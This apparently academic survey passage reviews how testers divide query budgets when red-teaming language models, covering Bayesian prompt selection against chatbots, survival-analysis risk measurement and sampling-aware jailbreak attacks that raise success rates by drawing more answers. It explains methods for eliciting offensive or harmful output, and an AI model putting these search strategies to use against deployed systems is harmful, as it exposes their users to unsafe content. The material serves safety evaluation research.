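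Asking a chat model how sure it is works less well than reading its probabilities. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that models rarely state a low confidence, so many texts would tie at the top of the scale. The paper also reports that stated confidence changed most where the attack changed the answer, and concludes that models are most vulnerable when unsure. That doesn't quite follow, because a large change during an attack is weak evidence of how confident the model was beforehand. *Who Flips?* (2026) is more relevant because it measured uncertainty before the challenge. It found that models that expressed more uncertainty were more likely to abandon their answer when given a counterargument, though this is a very different kind of attack from swapping synonyms.

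These results look better for confidence as a predictor than those of Raina and Gales, but they don't contradict them. A small fixed edit mostly flips answers that were already close to changing, and the margin measures that closeness. A search like TextFooler's can also flip a confident answer if the right synonym exists. The F1 scores also may not reflect some of the predictive accuracy at the top of the ranking.

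The fragile inputs also seem to vary more from one large model to another. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put irrelevant text, sometimes random made-up words, in front of benchmark questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the text corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. The affected questions were a small share of the total and differed largely from model to model. If synonym attacks behave the same way, ranking texts with a surrogate would help little against a large target, and the attacker would have to query the target itself to score each text.

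## Whether dividing a budget among prompts helps in testing large language models

A tester can learn which inputs are fragile from the target model's answers during the test, even if fragile inputs differ from one large model to the next. Developers of chat models do this in red teaming, where they try to provoke failures, such as offensive replies, before users encounter them. The experiments all use text, but almost none use word changes that must preserve a text's meaning.

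A chat model that writes free text has no label to flip, so a second model, the judge, decides whether each answer counts as a failure. Judges sometimes report false failures and miss real ones. The chat model also usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce ten harmless answers and then a harmful one. Testers generally start from a large pool of prompts, some of which cause a failure without any alteration.

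If each answer to a prompt fails with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one failure in n answers) = 1 − (1 − p)^n,

and the first failure takes 1/p answers on average.

### Which prompt next, and for how long

The tester has to decide which prompt to try next, how many answers to draw from it and when to end the test. In an invented pool of 100 prompts, 20 are weak and fail on 10% of answers, while the other 80 fail on 0.1%. A tester who draws up to ten answers from each prompt, and drops a prompt once it fails, will find about 14 failing prompts with 927 answers, or 67 answers per failing prompt. A tester who knew which prompts were weak could find nearly all 20 with about 200 answers, or ten per failing prompt.

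Without that knowledge, even a tester who watches the answers does best by always choosing the prompt with the fewest answers so far, which amounts to dividing the budget equally and dropping prompts that have failed. A fresh prompt from this pool has a 2.1% chance of failing on its first answer. After ten harmless answers, the prompt is probably one of the 80 strong ones, and the chance that its next answer fails is only 0.9%. The tester can do better only if the prompts resemble each other, so that a failure on one is evidence about others, or if the chance of failure changes from turn to turn in a conversation.

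Deciding when to stop testing is also hard, because the average failure rate can be misleading. In this pool it is 2.08% per answer. With that rate, the formula predicts that 100 answers per prompt would expose 88% of the prompts, but the true figure is 28%, because most of the failures come from the same 20 prompts. A forecast has to allow for these differences between prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that measurements on a small budget can accurately predict the risk on a much larger one, which would let a tester stop early without assuming that the untested answers are safe.

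Unequal budgets can also distort comparisons between attacks on large language models. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) therefore counts the queries used on each request until the attack succeeds or reaches its budget. In multi-turn conversations, *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that some attacks depend on a large search budget much more than others.

### Bayesian red teaming

In 2023, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, used the resemblance between prompts to choose which one to try next. Their targets are old by now, but the comparison with random choice is still the most direct evidence on the question. The method has four steps:

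1. Query the target with some prompts picked at random, and have the judge score each answer from −1 to 1. A score above zero is a failure.
2. Fit a statistical surrogate to the results. It takes a vector that represents a prompt's meaning and predicts the score, along with how uncertain the prediction is. Prompts similar to ones that failed get higher predictions.
3. Use the surrogate to pick the next batch of prompts from the pool, and query the target with them.
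4. Add the results to the record and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown scores as jointly normal. To pick prompts, the method first defines the value of a prompt u as

value(u) = f(u) − λ g(u).

Here f(u) is the judge's score, g(u) measures the overlap in wording among u and the failing prompts already found, and λ is the weight given to that overlap, which the method adjusts as it runs. The second term keeps the method from filling its list with near-duplicates. The method picks prompts by expected improvement, the average amount by which the value would exceed the best so far, counting shortfalls as zero.

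Expected improvement favours prompts whose predicted scores are uncertain. Ignoring overlap, suppose the reference value is zero and the surrogate predicts −0.2 for one prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and −0.4 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second has a lower predicted score but a 21% chance of scoring above zero, compared with 2% for the first. Its expected improvement is 0.060, against 0.0008 for the first, so the method tries it first. Lee and colleagues also cap past scores at zero when they set the reference, which directs the search towards finding more failures rather than the single worst one.

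The main test gave each method 20,000 queries to BlenderBot, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of queries that exposed a failure. The fixed ranking is a simple baseline that uses a classifier to score how offensive every prompt in the pool is, then queries the 20,000 most offensive. The last column shows the results when the surrogate also receives this score as input.

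| Pool | Prompts | Random | Surrogate | Fixed ranking | Surrogate with offensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Written by the model OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

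The surrogate found 2 to 13 times as many failures as random choice. On the Bloom pool, it found about 2,060, compared with 160 for random choice. But the fixed ranking, which is not updated during the test, beat the plain surrogate on three of the five pools. When both methods used the offensiveness score, learning from the answers increased the number of failures found by 59% on the Bloom pool, 27% on the OPT pool, and 11% or less on the others.

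Part of the reason is that the small pools had few failures left to find. If 1.1% of the 116,000 ConvAI2 prompts fail, that pool holds only about 1,280 failing prompts, so no method could score above 6.4% with 20,000 queries. The fixed ranking had already found about 960 of these failing prompts. The Bloom pool should hold about 8,000, and even the best of these methods found less than a third of them, so choosing prompts well could improve results much more there.

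The judge in these tests read the prompt and the reply together, so an offensive prompt might produce a "failure" even when the reply was fairly mild. This would inflate the failure rate of any method that looks for offensive prompts. Lee and colleagues largely addressed this problem by removing the offensive prompts from two pools and repeating the search. On the Bloom pool, the failure rate was 0.6% with random choice, 3.1% with the fixed ranking and 6.4% with the surrogate and the score. On ConvAI2, the rates were 0.8%, 3.4% and 3.4%.

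A fixed ranking can also do worse than random choice. In a test of GPT-3 on sentence continuation, with a budget of 10,000 queries, random choice found toxic continuations 34.1% of the time and the fixed ranking only 24.0%. The plain surrogate reached 50.6%, and adding the offensiveness score raised this to 59.1%, presumably because the surrogate could learn from the results how useful the score was. This is the best argument for learning during a test, since a tester who relies on a plausible ranking may do worse than chance and not notice without a random sample for comparison.

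With 5,000 queries to each of two chatbots built on GPT-3.5, the plain surrogate raised the failure rate from 35.5% to 76.3% on the first and from 10.7% to 40.4% on the second. The fixed ranking did clearly better on the first, at 85.4%, and about the same on the second, at 40.8%.

Lee and colleagues also built a version that edits prompts by replacing a few words. It uses one surrogate to predict how high a prompt could score after its best edit, and another to choose the edit. On the Bloom pool, 39.1% of its queries exposed failures, compared with 10.3% for the version without edits. On ConvAI2, it reached 44.0%, above the 6.4% ceiling for unedited prompts, because each prompt in the pool could be edited in many ways.

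### Dividing a budget to measure risk

Bayesian red teaming gives each unedited prompt one query, so it chooses which prompts to query but not how many times to query each. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) address the second choice in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. For each new prompt, they aim to predict a probable lower bound on the number of answers the model will give before its first unsafe one. For a target of 90%, the bound should be no higher than the true number for at least 90% of prompts.

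A limited budget makes it difficult to estimate when a prompt will first fail, because many prompts never fail during the test. If a prompt gives 50 safe answers and the tester stops, its first failure could come at answer 51 or at answer 50,000. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They handle it with survival analysis, which Davidov and colleagues apply to prompts.

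The tester starts with a rough predictor and computes, for each prompt i, a number of answers f_i within which the prompt has, say, a 20% estimated chance of failing. The tester then either runs the prompt for up to f_i answers, with probability π_i, or skips it. Each result gets a weight of 1/π_i to stand in for the skipped prompts, much as weights can correct a sample that favours some texts. Large weights make the estimate noisy, so the method picks the probabilities that minimise the average weight within the budget B:

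minimise the average of 1/π_i, subject to Σ f_i π_i ≤ B.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives π_i = c / √f_i, where the constant c depends on the budget and no probability can exceed 1. The expected number of answers from a prompt, π_i f_i, is then c√f_i.

Suppose half the prompts have an f of 25 and half an f of 400, and the budget averages 50 answers per prompt. An equal division offers each prompt 50 expected answers:

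| | Chance of running each kind | Expected answers for each kind | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1 and 0.125 | 25 and 50 | 4.5 |
| Optimised division | 0.8 and 0.2 | 20 and 80 | 3.1 |

The equal division gives prompts that need only 25 answers more than they can use, and it tests too few of the others. The optimised division gives four times as many answers to a prompt expected to fail late as to one expected to fail early. This is the opposite of attacking the most promising inputs first, and it makes sense because the aim is to measure accurately, not to find many failures.

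Davidov and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, using the first halves of 99,442 sentences as prompts and a toxicity classifier to judge the continuations. The optimised division stayed close to the 90% target at every budget, with little variation between runs. A simpler division, which set each prompt's limit at random regardless of the prompt, missed the target and varied widely when the budget was small. However, the budget excludes the answers used to train the predictor. Training took 500 answers for each of nearly 50,000 prompts, or about 25 million of the roughly 30 million answers in the experiment.

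The formal guarantee is also weaker than the measured results. With n prompts for calibration, a largest weight of γ and a permitted chance δ that the guarantee fails, it promises coverage of at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n),

where α is the target error rate. For 20,000 prompts, an α of 10%, a δ of 5% and weights up to 10, this comes to only about 72%. The guarantee holds on average over prompts like those in the test and says nothing about a chosen subset. Davidov and colleagues warn that a tester can't pick out the prompts with the lowest predictions and assume that 90% still applies to them, yet those are exactly the prompts that someone looking for failures would pick.

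In this method, the tester must fix each prompt's limit before seeing any answers. If testers gave up sooner on prompts whose answers looked safe, the limits would depend on the outcomes and the weights would no longer correct for the limits. *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses dynamic budget allocation for multi-turn conversations. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) builds on that paper and its predecessor for tasks that arrive one at a time.

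PROBE predicts an upper limit on how many steps an AI agent will need to complete each task. It then decides at random whether to run the task up to that limit, with a probability that depends on the results so far and the remaining budget. Later tasks can use any budget that earlier ones leave. If PROBE runs a task with probability 0.25 and the agent exceeds the limit, that error counts as four. These weights remain valid because PROBE fixes the probability for a task before seeing how that task turns out. It raises the limits after errors and lowers them after correct predictions.

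Maor Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software repair, document retrieval and instruction following, with a coverage target of 90%. In the retrieval test, the budget averaged 25 steps per task over 1,000 tasks. PROBE came closer to the target than a simpler method with the same kind of weights, and its limits were tighter. They prove that spending stays within the budget on average, and that coverage can't fall below the target by more than a margin calculated from the data. They note that the event could also be unsafe behaviour, but none of the three tests involves an attack. The results measure how accurate the limits are, not how many failures were found.

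### Improving a prompt or drawing more answers

Most jailbreak attacks use nearly all their computation to improve the prompt, and the tester then judges a single answer. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) asked whether some of that computation would be more effective if used to draw additional answers. This splits the budget for a single prompt between improving it and sampling answers, rather than dividing a budget among prompts.

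The experiments paired five existing attacks with four open models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests and a judge that scored answers from 0 to 1. An answer scoring above 0.5 counted as a success. Depending on the attack, one step of improving the prompt took as much computing as generating 35 to 392 more answers of 256 tokens. For GCG, the figure was 92 answers per step, so 250 steps take as much computing as 23,000 answers.

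Drawing more answers raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computing, and matched the original attacks' success rate with up to 100 times less. Drawing 100 to 200 answers usually took the least computing to match the original attacks' harm scores, and higher target scores required more answers. Whether the tester drew the answers at the end or throughout the attack made little difference.

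The number of answers can also change which model looks safer. The table shows GCG's success rates after 250 steps. The last column gives the calculated success rate that 50 answers would achieve if every request had the same chance of success on each answer.

| Target model | One answer | 50 answers | 50 answers, if all requests were equally weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 20% | 87% | over 99% |
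| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37% | 79% | over 99% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, with deeper safety training | 4% | 52% | 87% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, with a defence called Circuit Breakers | 2% | 11% | 64% |

Gemma 3 looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one answer but less safe with 50. In every row, the measured rate for 50 answers is below the calculated one, which means that attacks succeed often on some requests and rarely on others. The gap is widest for the model with Circuit Breakers, although its 2% is based on very few successes. A tester would need this unevenness to gain from choosing among requests. Beyer and colleagues used fixed schedules for all requests and left adapting the effort to each one for future work.

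### What carries over to small word changes

These studies support input selection in general better than they support its use with word-swapping attacks. Drawing more answers doesn't help with an ordinary classifier, because it always returns the same probabilities for the same text. It could help with a large model that labels texts by writing an answer, if the model's settings leave some randomness.

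Bayesian red teaming is closer, since it chooses from a pool and counts every query to the target. But its basic version looks for prompts that already cause a failure. For a classifier, that would mean finding texts it already gets wrong, which an attacker discards. The version that edits words resembles a text attack much more. Its first surrogate predicts how far the best edit could move the result, which is almost exactly what an attacker wants to know. However, it doesn't require the edited prompt to keep its original meaning. The main comparison also lacks a version that edits prompts picked at random, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the prompts and how much from editing them.

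A selector also has more room to improve on random choice when attacks rarely succeed. If random choice succeeds 0.8% of the time, a selector can multiply the success rate many times over. TextFooler succeeds on about 76% of short reviews against ELECTRA, so even a perfect selector could raise the success rate by a factor of only 1.3. When greedy search was limited to changing three words, it succeeded on 18% of long reviews, so a selector could raise the rate by a factor of up to 5.6.

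A selector that learns during the attack would also have far fewer results to learn from than Lee and colleagues' surrogate, which got one from each of its 20,000 queries in the main test. A greedy attack that can change any number of words averages about 430 queries on a long review, so 20,000 queries would cover only about 46 reviews. With a three-word limit, the sentence-level hybrid search averages about 50 queries per review, so it would cover nearly 400. That might be enough for a simple surrogate, especially if it also learned from how far each failed attack lowered the score.
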